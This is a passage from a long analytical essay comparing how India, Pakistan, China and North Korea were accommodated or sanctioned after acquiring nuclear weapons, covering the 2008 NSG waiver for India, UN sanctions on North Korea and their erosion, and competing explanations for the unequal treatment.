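Supporters of the deal argue that India was never going to disarm, so Srivastava calls asking it to sign the NPT a "dead end." On this view, the practical choice was between inspecting most of India's power reactors and inspecting fewer. Srivastava counts the new safeguards and export controls as a gain for non-proliferation, whatever one thinks of the rest of the deal.

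Perkovich quotes a different argument from Ashley Tellis, an adviser who championed the deal inside the Bush administration. Tellis reasoned that India had not spread nuclear technology, but only because successive governments had chosen not to. A later government might choose otherwise, so he thought it was worth giving India benefits that it would lose if it spread the technology. Mukherjee called India's non-proliferation record "impeccable". That ignores the dispute over CIRUS, but India's record on exports compares well with that of China, which apparently gave Pakistan a bomb design before joining the NPT.

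Perkovich replies that this rewarded India for doing what it was already obliged to do. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required every state to control sensitive exports, and India already claimed to be a responsible nuclear power. He also reports that Robert Joseph, the State Department's senior arms control official, privately disagreed with fixing inadequate rules by no longer enforcing them against India. Joseph (2005), in *Hearing on U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Initiative*, had defended the administration's policy before the Senate.

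Squassoni thinks some kind of exemption was probably inevitable, but that its terms were not. The waiver has none of the conditions in the Hyde Act, so American companies would have to trade under stricter rules than their competitors. She and Perkovich both wanted India to sign the test-ban treaty and stop making fissile material for weapons. Perkovich thinks other governments would probably have pushed for stronger terms if Washington had consulted them at the start. Even if they had, it is doubtful that India would have agreed. Singh's government nearly fell over the terms it did accept, and India could have declined the deal and kept its arsenal.

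The objection about fairness is harder to answer. More than 180 countries had given up nuclear weapons under the NPT and accepted full-scope safeguards, partly in return for nuclear trade. The waiver gave India that trade without requiring either. WILPF goes further and argues that the waiver violates the NPT. Article III(2) does not clearly support this, because it requires safeguards only on the exported material, and the waiver keeps that requirement. But the NPT's members agreed in 1995 that new supply should require full-scope safeguards, and the waiver is hard to reconcile with that agreement.

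### Whether imported uranium freed India's own for weapons

The most concrete objection to the deal is that imported fuel frees India's own uranium for weapons. Before the deal, India's power stations and its weapons programme competed for the same scarce domestic uranium. If the civilian reactors run on imports, India can use its own uranium in the eight reactors outside safeguards and extract plutonium from their spent fuel. Inspectors would find no violation, because none of the imported uranium would be used in weapons. Perkovich adds that a stockpile of imported fuel would help India withstand the penalties for a new nuclear test, and that suppliers with reactors under construction there would have their own reasons to oppose sanctions.

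The deal created this opportunity, but it is less clear how much India has used it. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026, up from about 180 a year earlier (Outlook Business, 2026). Pakistan, which did not obtain a waiver, has about 170. If imported uranium had been decisive, the gap would probably be wider. The comparison is imperfect, because Pakistan may have built more in response to the deal, as Perkovich feared it would. Warhead counts also leave out any plutonium that India has produced but not yet put into weapons.

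The fast breeder reactor has so far mattered even less. It did not sustain a chain reaction until April 2026, nearly 18 years after the waiver, according to Rediff's *India eyes 30 GW private nuclear capacity by 2047* (2026). It could become a large source of unsafeguarded plutonium, so the objection may look stronger in ten years.

India has meanwhile improved its ability to deliver nuclear warheads. It has fielded a missile that can carry several of them, and Kristensen and Korda think it may have started deploying a small number on a submarine. They see a growing emphasis on longer-range weapons that seem aimed at China. The American strategists behind the deal had hoped for an India able to balance China, but non-proliferation specialists had warned about that same outcome.

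### What India has bought since

India began arranging uranium imports almost immediately after the exemption. In February 2009 it agreed to buy 2,000 tonnes from Russia. It also signed an agreement with Kazakhstan that covered uranium deliveries, and was reportedly negotiating with France for 300 tonnes a year. Access to foreign uranium was the exemption's quickest benefit, and it directly addressed the fuel shortage that had held back India's reactors.

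Reactor sales have disappointed the suppliers. Before the waiver, France had reached an understanding to build six reactors and Russia to build four more. By December 2025, India had 24 operable reactors and six under construction, according to World Nuclear News' *India's nuclear-focused SHANTI Bill completes legislative process* (2025). Four of the six are Russian units at Kudankulam. No French or American reactor was under construction, and no reactor sold since the waiver had started operating.

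The main obstacle for American companies was a nuclear liability act that India's parliament passed in 2010. It allowed a plant's operator to recover compensation from its suppliers after an accident, whereas the international conventions place liability on the operator alone. *Back in Play*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that foreign companies found the risk commercially unacceptable and that an insurance pool set up in 2015 did not change their minds. The United States had done more than any other country to open the market, but after 17 years it had not sold India a power reactor.

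India's SHANTI Act, which received presidential assent on 20 December 2025, repealed the 2010 liability act and ended suppliers' liability except where a contract provides for it. It also allows private companies to build and run reactors. The government wants 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047, against about 9 today. The head of India's Atomic Energy Commission told the news agency PTI that he expected private companies to provide about 30 gigawatts of that. CSIS doubts that nuclear power will grow that much, since solar power with storage is cheaper.

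Lawyers disagree about whether the act is fully in force. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* gives 21 December 2025 as its starting date, but Chambers, a legal publisher, reports that different parts take effect only when the government announces them. The government was still consulting on the detailed rules in August and September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*. The draft rules would require a foreign reactor design to be approved in its country of origin and already operating somewhere. Any newly sold American reactor is therefore unlikely to produce electricity before the 2030s.

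### Exempt from the rules but not a member

In June 2011 the NSG tightened its rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology and made NPT membership one of the criteria for receiving it. India's waiver had left these exports subject to the group's separate rules, so members could narrow the exemption by changing those rules, without reopening the waiver. The waiver provides for consulting India on changes to the guidelines but gives India no vote.

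India objected to the new rules. In *Suo Moto Statement in Lok Sabha*, Foreign Minister Krishna told parliament that the 2008 exemption remained the basis of all cooperation and that India would accept no preconditions. He cited assurances from the United States, France and Russia that the rules did not detract from the exemption, but as he quoted them, none included a promise to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology. Krishna also said that India had mastered both by itself, so it lost little in practice. Still, the episode made membership more attractive, because as a member India could have blocked the change.

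India applied to join the NSG in May 2016. China, which has a veto there, has held up the application on the ground that India has not signed the NPT. India has been admitted to the three other main export-control groups, which cover missiles, chemical and biological materials, and conventional arms, but China is not a member of any of them.

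## Why is North Korea still under sanctions, and how well do they hold?

North Korea is the only one of the three states that joined the NPT, promising every other member not to build nuclear weapons, and then built them. It joined in December 1985, after the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying power reactors, which it never delivered.

### A breach, an exit and a test

New members are supposed to bring a safeguards agreement into force within 18 months, but North Korea took more than six years. When IAEA inspectors began work in 1992, North Korea told them it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Their samples suggested it had done so several times and might have more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites that seemed to hold waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and on 1 April the agency's board found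 it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council.

North Korea was still a member at that point, although it had given notice of withdrawal, which it later suspended. Its final departure in January 2003, under Article X, did not undo a breach it had committed ten years earlier. Some governments have since proposed rules that would keep a departing state liable for such breaches.

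The Security Council imposed no sanctions for either the breach or the withdrawal. The IAEA referred North Korea to the Council again in February 2003, but the Council took no action. It adopted its first sanctions resolution, 1718, in October 2006, almost four years after the withdrawal and five days after the first nuclear test. The Council acted under its power to deal with threats to peace, and its decisions under that power bind every UN member, including those outside the NPT. Leaving the treaty therefore gave North Korea no legal protection from sanctions.

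The Council was much gentler with India. After the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998, it condemned both countries and called on them to stop their weapons programmes, but it imposed no sanctions.

### Two offers that required disarmament

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, the United States promised North Korea two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. North Korea froze its plutonium production and agreed to dismantle the facilities as the new reactors neared completion. The freeze lasted eight years. In late 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each side blamed the other, and the United States was far behind schedule on the reactors, which never got much beyond their foundations.

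President Trump made the second attempt when he met Kim Jong Un in Singapore in June 2018 and in Hanoi in February 2019. In Hanoi, Kim offered to dismantle the nuclear complex at Yongbyon if the main economic sanctions of 2016 and 2017 ended. Trump wanted more, because North Korea also had enrichment facilities elsewhere, and the talks collapsed. Kim asked for relief for civilian trade and did not make an issue of the arms embargo, which is good evidence that the trade sanctions were the ones that hurt.

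Both offers held out accommodation as payment for giving up the weapons programme, whereas India's exemption in 2008 let it keep its arsenal.

### What the ten resolutions prohibit

The Security Council adopted ten sanctions resolutions between October 2006 and December 2017, in response to six nuclear tests and repeated missile launches. China and Russia voted for all ten, which remain legally binding on all UN members. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments that report on violations, lists the resolutions in *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025). The table groups the main measures by type.

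| Type of measure | What the resolutions prohibit or limit | Main resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Arms | All arms trade with North Korea in either direction, and military training | 1718 (2006), 1874 (2009), 2270 (2016) |
| Weapons programmes | Nuclear and missile goods; named people and companies also face asset freezes and travel bans | 1718, extended by 2087 and 2094 (2013) and 2356 (2017) |
| Luxury goods | Sales to North Korea of items such as jewellery, yachts and luxury cars | 1718, 2094 |
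| Banking | Accounts and branches linking North Korean banks with foreign ones | 2094, 2270, 2321 (2016) |
| North Korean exports | Coal, iron, lead and seafood; then textiles; then food, machinery and wood | 2371, 2375 and 2397 (all 2017) |
| Oil | No more than 500,000 barrels of refined products and 4 million barrels of crude a year | 2375, 2397 |
| Industrial imports | Machinery, vehicles and most metals | 2397 |
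| Workers abroad | No new work permits; then the return of all workers by December 2019 | 2375, 2397 |

For the first ten years the sanctions targeted the weapons programmes, the people who ran them and luxury goods for the elite. From March 2016 the Council targeted the economy as a whole. It moved quickly on coal, then North Korea's most valuable export. Resolution 2270 banned coal sales but exempted those meant to support people's livelihoods, which left much to the buyer's judgement. In November 2016 the Council replaced the exemption with an annual ceiling of 7.5 million tonnes or $400 million, whichever came first, and in August 2017 it banned the trade outright.

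By then North Korea had carried out five nuclear tests, and a sixth followed a month later. North Korea has been under UN sanctions for twenty years, but sanctions that could do serious economic damage have existed for only about half that time. They came too late to affect the decision to build a bomb and could at most change the economic cost of keeping it.

### What the sanctions have done to trade

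North Korea exported goods worth $1.77 billion in 2017 and $469 million in 2025, according to South Korean trade-agency data in The Korea Times' *N. Korea's exports hit 8-year high in 2025* (2026). Some of that difference could be due to the pandemic, because trade collapsed when North Korea closed its border in 2020 to keep out Covid-19. But 2025 was the best year for exports since 2017, so exports in 2018 and 2019 must have been even lower. They had therefore fallen by at least 73% before the pandemic began. The Security Council had just banned most of what North Korea sold, and it is hard to think of another cause that could have cut exports so fast.

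North Korea earns little from the goods it can still sell legally. Its largest export to China in 2025 was wigs and other hair products, worth $191 million, or about two-fifths of its total official exports. TimesLIVE's *China's 2025 trade with North Korea rebounds to pre-Covid levels* (2026) also shows that North Korea bought $208 million of processed hair and wool from China for making wigs, which is more than it earned from selling the finished goods there.

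North Korea's trade with China, which makes up 98 percent of its official trade, has recovered to its pre-pandemic level. It was $2.79 billion in 2019, $2.74 billion in 2025, and $2.53 billion in the first ten months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026). A road bridge across the Yalu River, which runs along the border, opened in October 2026 after standing unused for 12 years.

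Trade's return to its 2019 level shows only that it has recovered from the pandemic, because all ten resolutions were already in force that year. It is weak evidence that the sanctions have failed, since most of the trade consists of Chinese sales of goods the resolutions allow, such as soybean oil, flour and fabrics. North Korea's exports, which the resolutions restrict most heavily, are still at about a quarter of their 2017 value.

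The import rules also still hold back industry. Lim Soo-ho, an analyst at a research institute run by South Korea's intelligence service, says in Hindustan Times' *Economic cooperation, nuclear weapons and shift from Russia* that the economy has grown modestly in recent years, but that the limits on machinery and parts are a major obstacle to further development. Joung Eun-lee, of the state-run Korea Institute for National Unification, told the Straits Times that large joint projects with China, including tourism, would remain difficult without sanctions relief.

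North Korea imported goods worth $2.66 billion in 2025, and its official exports paid for less than a fifth of them. It must have covered the rest by other means, and enforcement has weakened most against those means.

### How Russia ended the monitoring

From 2009 a Panel of Experts monitored the sanctions for the Security Council, publishing 20 reports between 2010 and 2024. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate, which expired on 30 April. The monitoring team says the Panel had begun to investigate North Korean arms shipments to Russia, and that Russia wanted to prevent independent scrutiny.

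Russia could do this alone because the mandate needed regular renewal. The sanctions themselves have no end date, so lifting them takes a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Russia and China can likewise veto new sanctions, as they did in May 2022 when they blocked an American draft that responded to North Korean missile launches. The Council has adopted no new sanctions since 2017, and the existing ones will probably remain in law for as long as any one of the three Western members wants to keep them.

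Eleven countries set up the monitoring team in October 2024 to carry on the Panel's work: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. It has issued three reports, on military cooperation with Russia, on cyber activities and on workers abroad. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*, published with the third report in September 2026, the team asks the Security Council to bring the Panel back.

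The team can collect evidence, but it has less standing than the Panel. All its members oppose North Korea's programme, and some Council members apparently give its reports less weight because it has no UN mandate. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026), a briefing from an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, adds that the Council's sanctions committee had no chair going into August 2026. Council members had been unable to agree on who should lead which committees.

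### Shells, oil, labour and stolen cryptocurrency

Russia has become the most serious violator of the sanctions it voted for. One government in the MSMT reported that Russian ships carried as many as 9 million artillery shells and rockets from North Korea in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research group that works from public evidence, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025. The gap is a reason for some caution about the governments' figures, but even the lower estimate would be an enormous breach of the arms embargo. North Korea also sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024, by one member government's count, and more than 11,000 soldiers, whose deployment both countries acknowledged in April 2025.

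In return, according to the team, Russia has supplied air-defence equipment and electronic jamming systems. It has also shared data on how the North Korean missiles performed in Ukraine, which has helped improve their guidance. If this is correct, a permanent member of the Security Council is now helping a programme that the Council has ordered North Korea to abandon.

The oil limit has done no better. The Panel found that North Korea exceeded it every year from 2018. Deliveries reported to the UN committee for 2024 came to only about 60 percent of the permitted 500,000 barrels. But the Open Source Centre and the BBC counted 43 visits by North Korean tankers to a Russian terminal between March and October that year, and estimated that the tankers carried away more than a million barrels.

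UN sanctions required all North Korean workers abroad to return home by December 2019. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 were still working in at least 17 countries, nearly all of them in China and Russia. The North Korean government takes 80 to 90 percent of their wages, which brought it between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. Some of the workers build military drones in Russian factories, and Russia disguises many of its North Korean workers as students.

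These ranges are wide because outsiders can see so little. But even the low estimate of the workers' earnings nearly equals North Korea's official exports, and the high estimate is well above them. Some enforcement remains. Between 10,000 and 20,000 workers left China from 2023 to 2025, though about 10,000 new ones had arrived by January 2026.

Cryptocurrency theft may bring in more than either exports or labour. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, more than three times the country's official exports for the whole year. Thieves rarely convert everything they steal into usable money, but they don't need trading partners, ports or customs clearance. Theft therefore bypasses the trade bans, which the Security Council wrote for a country that earned its living from coal and textiles.

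The ban on luxury goods is the sanction that is most visibly failing. Korea JoongAng Daily's *No mention of denuclearization, Korean Peninsula in Kim's state visit to China* reports that Kim's motorcade included two Maybach limousines with North Korea's national emblem when he arrived in Beijing in December 2026.

### The arsenal after twenty years

The first resolution required North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons completely, verifiably and irreversibly. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimates that North Korea may have assembled around 60 warheads. SIPRI thinks the country has enough fissile material for at least 30 more and is speeding up production. In April 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, gave a more cautious estimate of "a few dozen" warheads. In June North Korea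 unveiled a new facility that South Korea identified as a uranium enrichment plant.

Sanctions may have slowed North Korea's weapons programme, though nobody can say how many warheads it would have had without them. Investigators in Ukraine found recently made foreign components in the remains of North Korean missiles, so the country can still get parts, though presumably with more trouble and at a higher price than an ordinary customer. But if the purpose was to make North Korea disarm, the sanctions have failed. They have made the country poorer, and its government has protected the weapons programme from the consequences.

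### Has anyone accepted the arsenal?

Weak enforcement differs from accommodation, although the difference may matter little to North Korea while lorries keep crossing the new bridge. A government that ignores a sanction leaves it in place for everyone else, and can start enforcing it again without reversing any formal decision. North Korea's gains therefore depend on what Russia and China need. Russia will need fewer shells when the war in Ukraine ends, and Lim Soo-ho believes this is why Kim is turning back to China as a safety net. India, by contrast, can openly sign a fuel contract with any willing supplier.

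The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reports that the United States, Australia and the European Union also recently introduced new sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and workers abroad. North Korea replied that pressure would not affect its position as a nuclear weapons state.

Russia has come closest to accepting the weapons. It signed a strategic partnership treaty with North Korea in June 2024, and three months later its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called denuclearisation a closed issue. That amounts to tolerating the arsenal, which is the first of the four degrees of accommodation and the only one Russia can grant alone.

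China's position is less clear. Kim made a state visit to Beijing on 1 and 2 December 2026, the first by a North Korean leader in 44 years, and Xi Jinping promised more trade and cross-border infrastructure. The published accounts of that visit, and of Kim and Xi's meetings in September 2025 and June 2026, did not mention denuclearisation. But in May 2026 Trump said, after meeting Xi, that the two had "confirmed their shared goal to denuclearize North Korea."

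On 3 December, a senior official in South Korea's presidential office told reporters that China had never used words that recognised North Korea as a nuclear weapons state, and that Washington had confirmed it would not do so either. The official, quoted in The Korea Times' *China does not recognize North Korea as nuclear power*, pointed to a declaration the previous month in which China, Russia and the United States committed to preventing proliferation. He conceded that silence could send North Korea the wrong message and said his government opposed any easing of sanctions.

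South Korea has an obvious interest in saying this, and it was speaking for two other governments. Still, it is probably right about formal status. Recognition would bring China little that it can't already get from friendly relations, and it would annoy Washington. But North Korea can do without China's recognition if Xi stops asking it to disarm and sells it more each year.

### Trump's offer and Kim's silence

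American policy has become less clear too. Before his Asian tour in the autumn of 2025, Trump called North Korea "sort of a nuclear power", according to The Standard's *Why Kim didn't meet Trump, despite the hype* (2026). The remark had no legal effect, and the United States, Japan and South Korea reaffirmed that they wanted complete denuclearisation a few weeks before his next Asian tour, in November 2026.

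Trump had ordered a cut in military exercises with South Korea in August, and during that second trip he repeatedly offered to meet Kim. Kim gave no public reply and spent the week visiting a tourist development, a naval university and building sites. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump sought Kim summit before Asia trip* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the two sides had explored a meeting but that North Korea set conditions the United States could not accept.

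According to the report, American officials discussed declaring an end to the Korean War, which stopped in 1953 without a peace treaty, and opening liaison offices. They also considered a statement that would ask North Korea to limit nuclear and missile tests, without recognising it as a nuclear state or demanding that it dismantle its programme. An administration official denied any push for a summit, and the White House said its position on denuclearisation had not changed. If the report is accurate, though, the United States came close to offering North Korea tolerance of its weapons without legal status, and North Korea didn't take it.

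PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that a few days later Kim toured plants that make nuclear material and called for more weapons. In February he had said that North Korea and the United States could coexist peacefully if Washington accepted his nuclear programme, and would otherwise face permanent confrontation.

### Whether to settle for limits

Many specialists now think that other governments should try to limit North Korea's arsenal instead of waiting for it to disarm. John Delury, a historian of China and Korea, told the Hindustan Times that "a realism about the prospects of negotiated denuclearization has settled into Beijing". He thinks most Korea experts in Washington share that realism. Supporters of limits point out that the arsenal has grown from nothing to about 60 warheads during twenty years of demands for disarmament, and they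 argue that a country with 60 warheads is less dangerous than one with 200.

Seismographs detect nuclear explosions, and satellites and radar detect long-range missile launches, so other countries could also verify a ban on tests fairly easily without sending anyone to North Korea. A ban would have some value, because engineers can't be confident in a new warhead or missile they have never tested. North Korea has not tested a nuclear weapon since 2017, so a ban on nuclear tests would not interrupt anything it is doing now, but it is still testing missiles.

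South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has supported a version of this. In September 2025 he told the BBC that he would accept a freeze on production as an interim step, as long as disarmament remained the final goal. He said North Korea was adding 15 to 20 weapons a year. SIPRI's estimates rose by only about ten between 2025 and 2026, so his figure may be too high, but either rate would support the argument for a freeze.

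Those who insist on disarmament have good answers to some of this. A freeze on production, unlike a ban on tests, would need inspectors inside North Korea, and there have been none since 2009. The inspectors would have to find undeclared enrichment plants, a problem that helped wreck the Hanoi talks. North Korea would also want sanctions relief in return, and granting it would give up the other side's main means of pressure while leaving the 60 warheads in place.

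A deal made by Washington could also leave America's allies worse off. Limits on long-range missiles would protect American cities but would not cover the shorter-range missiles that threaten South Korea. North Korea says it has deployed 250 launchers for these missiles to frontline units. The South Korean official who spoke on 3 December said an agreement that left out his country's position would be hard to sustain.

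The most common argument for still demanding that North Korea disarm is about what others would infer from silence. The Korea Times' *China must commit to NK denuclearization* (2026), an editorial about the state visit, urges Beijing to say plainly that it still wants this, and argues that doing so would push diplomacy towards disarmament. That seems optimistic, since China supported ten resolutions containing the demand and North Korea kept building weapons. Repeating the demand would be more useful for its effect on third countries, which might otherwise conclude that a state only has to wait for its weapons to be accepted.

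In principle the two positions are compatible, since a government can keep disarmament as its stated goal and bargain over limits in the meantime. Lee's proposal does this, and the reported American statement came close. But Kim insists that Washington drop the goal before he will talk. Washington would then have to give North Korea the concession it wants most before negotiating the limits it would get in return.

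Kim Jong Un has little reason to reduce his demands at present. Duyeon Kim, of the Asan Institute in Seoul, says he is getting everything he needs from Putin and Xi. That may change if the war in Ukraine ends and Russia stops buying shells. North Korea would then depend almost entirely on China, and the ban on industrial machinery would matter more to its economic plans. An offer of limits in exchange for partial sanctions relief would have a better chance then than it had in November 2026.

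## Why were the three states treated so differently?

China, India and North Korea differ in so many ways that almost any theory could explain why other governments accommodated two of them and not the third. Pakistan is a better comparison for India because it also stayed outside the NPT, and both countries openly tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The United States lifted its test sanctions against both countries on the same day in September 2001. But in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) exempted only India from its full-scope safeguards condition, and Pakistan still has no waiver.

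The table compares the four states as of December 2026, with waiting times counted from the first test. The figures for tolerance are rough, because governments seldom announce that they have stopped trying to reverse another state's weapons programme.

| | China | India | Pakistan | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Promise broken** | None under the NPT | Peaceful-use promises to Canada and the United States (disputed) | None under the NPT | NPT and safeguards agreement |
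| **First test** | 1964 | 1974 | 1998 | 2006 |
| **Years until tolerance** | About 4 | About 31 | Tolerated before testing, penalised from 1990, tolerated again after 3 | 18 from Russia; American position unclear |
| **Years until sanctions relief** | No UN sanctions to lift | 27 (3 after its 1998 tests) | 3 | None after 20 |
| **Years until nuclear trade** | At most 27 with Europe and Japan, 34 with the United States | 34 | No waiver after 28, but China sells it reactors | None after 20 |
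| **Years until legal status** | 4 until the NPT offered it, 27 until China joined | Excluded by the 1967 date | Excluded by the 1967 date | Excluded by the 1967 date |
| **Ties to the United States** | Hostile in 1964, much better by the 1980s | Distant for decades, close from 2005 | Close during wars in Afghanistan | Hostile |
| **Market for suppliers** | Very large | Large | Small | Very small |
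| **Export record** | Bad before 1992, better since | Good | Very bad | Bad |
| **Main concessions** | NPT duties and export controls | Inspection of 14 of 22 power reactors; a voluntary halt to tests | Help in Afghanistan; tighter export controls after 2004 | A plutonium freeze from 1994 to 2002 |

### Breaking a treaty

North Korea's treatment fits the idea that other states punish a country for breaking a treaty. It is the only one of the four that joined the NPT before building weapons and the only one under UN sanctions. But that idea does not explain why India got the waiver and Pakistan did not. Pakistan had promised nothing under the treaty, while Canada and the United States accused India of breaking promises made directly to them.

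US law required the 1998 sanctions on India and Pakistan because both counted as non-nuclear-weapon states and had carried out nuclear tests, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. Neither country had signed the NPT, so these sanctions did not depend on a broken treaty either. The Security Council likewise imposed sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme only after the country tested a weapon, not when it broke the treaty.

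A breach may matter more later, when a state asks for an exception. In *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal*, George Perkovich suggested that NSG members resolve not to trade with any state that is violating its safeguards obligations. Because India would meet that standard and North Korea would not, a supplier could defend India's exemption and still refuse North Korea one on principle.

### Being useful to a great power

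Pakistan's history is the best evidence that strategic usefulness matters, because American treatment of it changed several times while its treaty status and market size hardly changed. In April 1979 President Carter cut off aid over a secret uranium enrichment programme. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Pakistan became the route for American aid to the Afghan resistance. Pakistan itself received about $600 million a year during the 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission*.

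From 1985 a law called the Pressler amendment allowed this aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush did so until 1990, when Bush declined. The last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan the year before. Pakistan's programme advanced throughout this period, so its progress alone can't explain why the United States gave aid in one decade and withheld it in the next.

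Washington needed Pakistan again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush lifted the nuclear sanctions on 22 September, and two days later the United States agreed to reschedule $379 million of Pakistan's debt. In October Congress let him waive a ban on aid to governments that had seized power in a coup, as Pakistan's had in 1999. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said that lifting the sanctions signalled that "we will stand by our friends who stand by us", according to USINFO's *Bush Lifts Sanctions Against India, Pakistan* (2001).

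India benefited from the same emergency. The Bush administration had wanted to ease sanctions on India for months, and the Arms Control Association reports that the decision on Pakistan allowed it to announce relief for both countries. The relief mattered less to India than to Pakistan. India's finance minister said the sanctions had not affected its economy apart from some defence supplies. India won the larger concession seven years later because it was useful as a counterweight to China.

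Russia has badly needed North Korea's shells and soldiers, but the UN sanctions on North Korea remain because Russia cannot lift them without American, British and French consent. Being useful to another state seems to help most when that state also controls the penalty. That would also explain why Pakistan's help in Afghanistan ended American sanctions, which the president could waive, but did not lead to an NSG waiver, which needed every member's consent.

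### What the buyer is worth

Perkovich thinks the main nuclear exporters favoured India because it was a potentially large market and Pakistan was not. Squassoni also thought smaller countries could not object for long once the United States, France and Russia expected substantial gains. Like India and Pakistan, Israel stayed outside the NPT, and it has long had an undeclared arsenal. It has no waiver either, although it is a close American partner. Perkovich groups it with Pakistan as a country without a comparable market.

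Commercial interests helped even Pakistan a little. In July 1998, two months after the tests, Congress exempted agricultural credits from the sanctions because American wheat growers wanted to keep selling to Pakistan. The sellers' influence in Washington probably mattered as much as the buyer's wealth.

The commercial explanation fits China less well. China had an enormous potential market, but American companies could not sell it reactors until 1998, 34 years after its first test. India also waited 34 years after its first test for its exemption. A large market gave American companies a reason to want the trade, but it did not stop Congress from delaying that trade.

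### Chinese reactors for Pakistan

Pakistan has bought reactors without a waiver because one supplier, China, is willing to sell them. China had contracts for two reactors at Chashma when it joined the NSG in 2004. It then told the other members that it would supply Pakistan with no more, according to *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs, 2011), which cites people present at the time. By 2010 China was preparing to build two more.

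China argued that an agreement it made before joining the NSG covered the new reactors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative dates that agreement to 2003, while World Politics Review's *China and Pakistan Renew Atomic Friendship* dates it to 1985. Neither date explains why China had told the group it would stop at two reactors.

Other NSG members asked for clarification at their 2010 meeting and received vague assurances. A year later, Hibbs thought the group was drifting towards tacit acceptance. He and two colleagues proposed conditions under which any state outside the NPT could qualify for trade, partly because they expected China and Pakistan to go ahead without any conditions otherwise. The two countries did go ahead, and *China Constructs Nuclear Reactor in Pakistan* (Huang, 2023) reported the groundbreaking for a fifth reactor at Chashma. Workers poured its first concrete in December 2024.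 The agreement for that reactor dates from 2017, which makes the claim of an old commitment harder to believe.

Pakistan's purchasing power does not explain these sales well. China was to finance 80 percent of the $1.9 billion cost of the third and fourth reactors, according to the American Foreign Policy Council. Nuclear Engineering International's *Chashma 5 safeguards approved* puts the cost of the fifth at about $4.8 billion, also financed largely by Chinese credit. Exporters often lend to their customers, but loans this generous suggest that China was also supporting an ally against India.

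Pakistan has done better than India at getting working reactors from abroad. China has supplied the third and fourth Chashma reactors since 2010, whereas no foreign reactor sold to India since its waiver was running at the end of 2025. India, however, can now get uranium from several countries and make suppliers compete. Pakistan depends on China's willingness to keep selling and lending, and on other NSG members' reluctance to challenge the sales.

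### Khan's network and India's record

India and Pakistan differed most sharply in the nuclear technology that left each country after it had developed its own. A. Q. Khan stole plans for an enrichment plant while working at a European nuclear facility in the Netherlands, and later led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work. In the 1990s he built an illicit network that supplied enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Investigators also found plans for an atomic bomb in Libya. How far Pakistan's government was involved is disputed, but it refused to let American intelligence officials question Khan.

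This may be why Pakistan did not get a deal like India's. *end of aq network* (2009), an article reposted on a blog, says that President Bush, visiting Islamabad just after India, refused Pakistan such a deal because of its past proliferation. That is a weak source for a president's motives. Even if Bush gave this reason, it was also more convenient to give in Islamabad than saying that Pakistan was a poor customer or of little use against China.

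Pakistan did not lose American aid because of the network. In 2005, after Khan's activities had become public, the Bush administration asked Congress for $698 million in aid to Pakistan for the following year, part of a five-year package worth $3 billion. The Congressional Research Service described the United States as repeatedly putting non-proliferation second to other goals in its dealings with both Pakistan and India.

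India partly fits the idea that good conduct earns accommodation. *Nuclear Stigma and Deviance in Global Governance* argues that states which break nuclear norms sometimes correct their behaviour so that powerful states do not permanently label them rogues, and it cites India after 1974 as an example. India kept its technology largely to itself. But it tested again in 1998, which is hard to describe as correcting its behaviour, and the waiver came only ten years later.

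China doesn't fit the explanation based on conduct well, since it had apparently given Pakistan a bomb design and had sold nuclear materials without safeguards before it joined the NPT with full legal status. Judgments of conduct may also depend on who makes them. Rabinowitz (2020), reviewing a book by the political scientist Michal Smetana, describes how dominant states try to label others nuclear deviants. If Washington is more forgiving of countries it wants as partners, India's good reputation may result partly from its usefulness.

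### Whether time is enough

China and India support the view that penalties fade with time, since both eventually gained nuclear trade with the United States. This need not take decades, as Pakistan obtained relief from American sanctions a little over three years after its tests. Relations can also get worse with time, as they did when Pakistan lost American aid in 1990 after years of tolerance.

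The cases without a waiver are also younger. Pakistan will match India's wait only in 2032, and North Korea only in 2040, so their failure to obtain a waiver so far is weak evidence that they never will. Suppose each had a one in 34 chance every year of obtaining a waiver like India's. North Korea would then have about a 55 percent chance of still waiting after 20 years, and Pakistan about a 43 percent chance after 28. If their chances were independent, both would still be waiting about a quarter of the time. This calculation is only illustrative, because one state's experience is a poor basis for choosing the annual chance.

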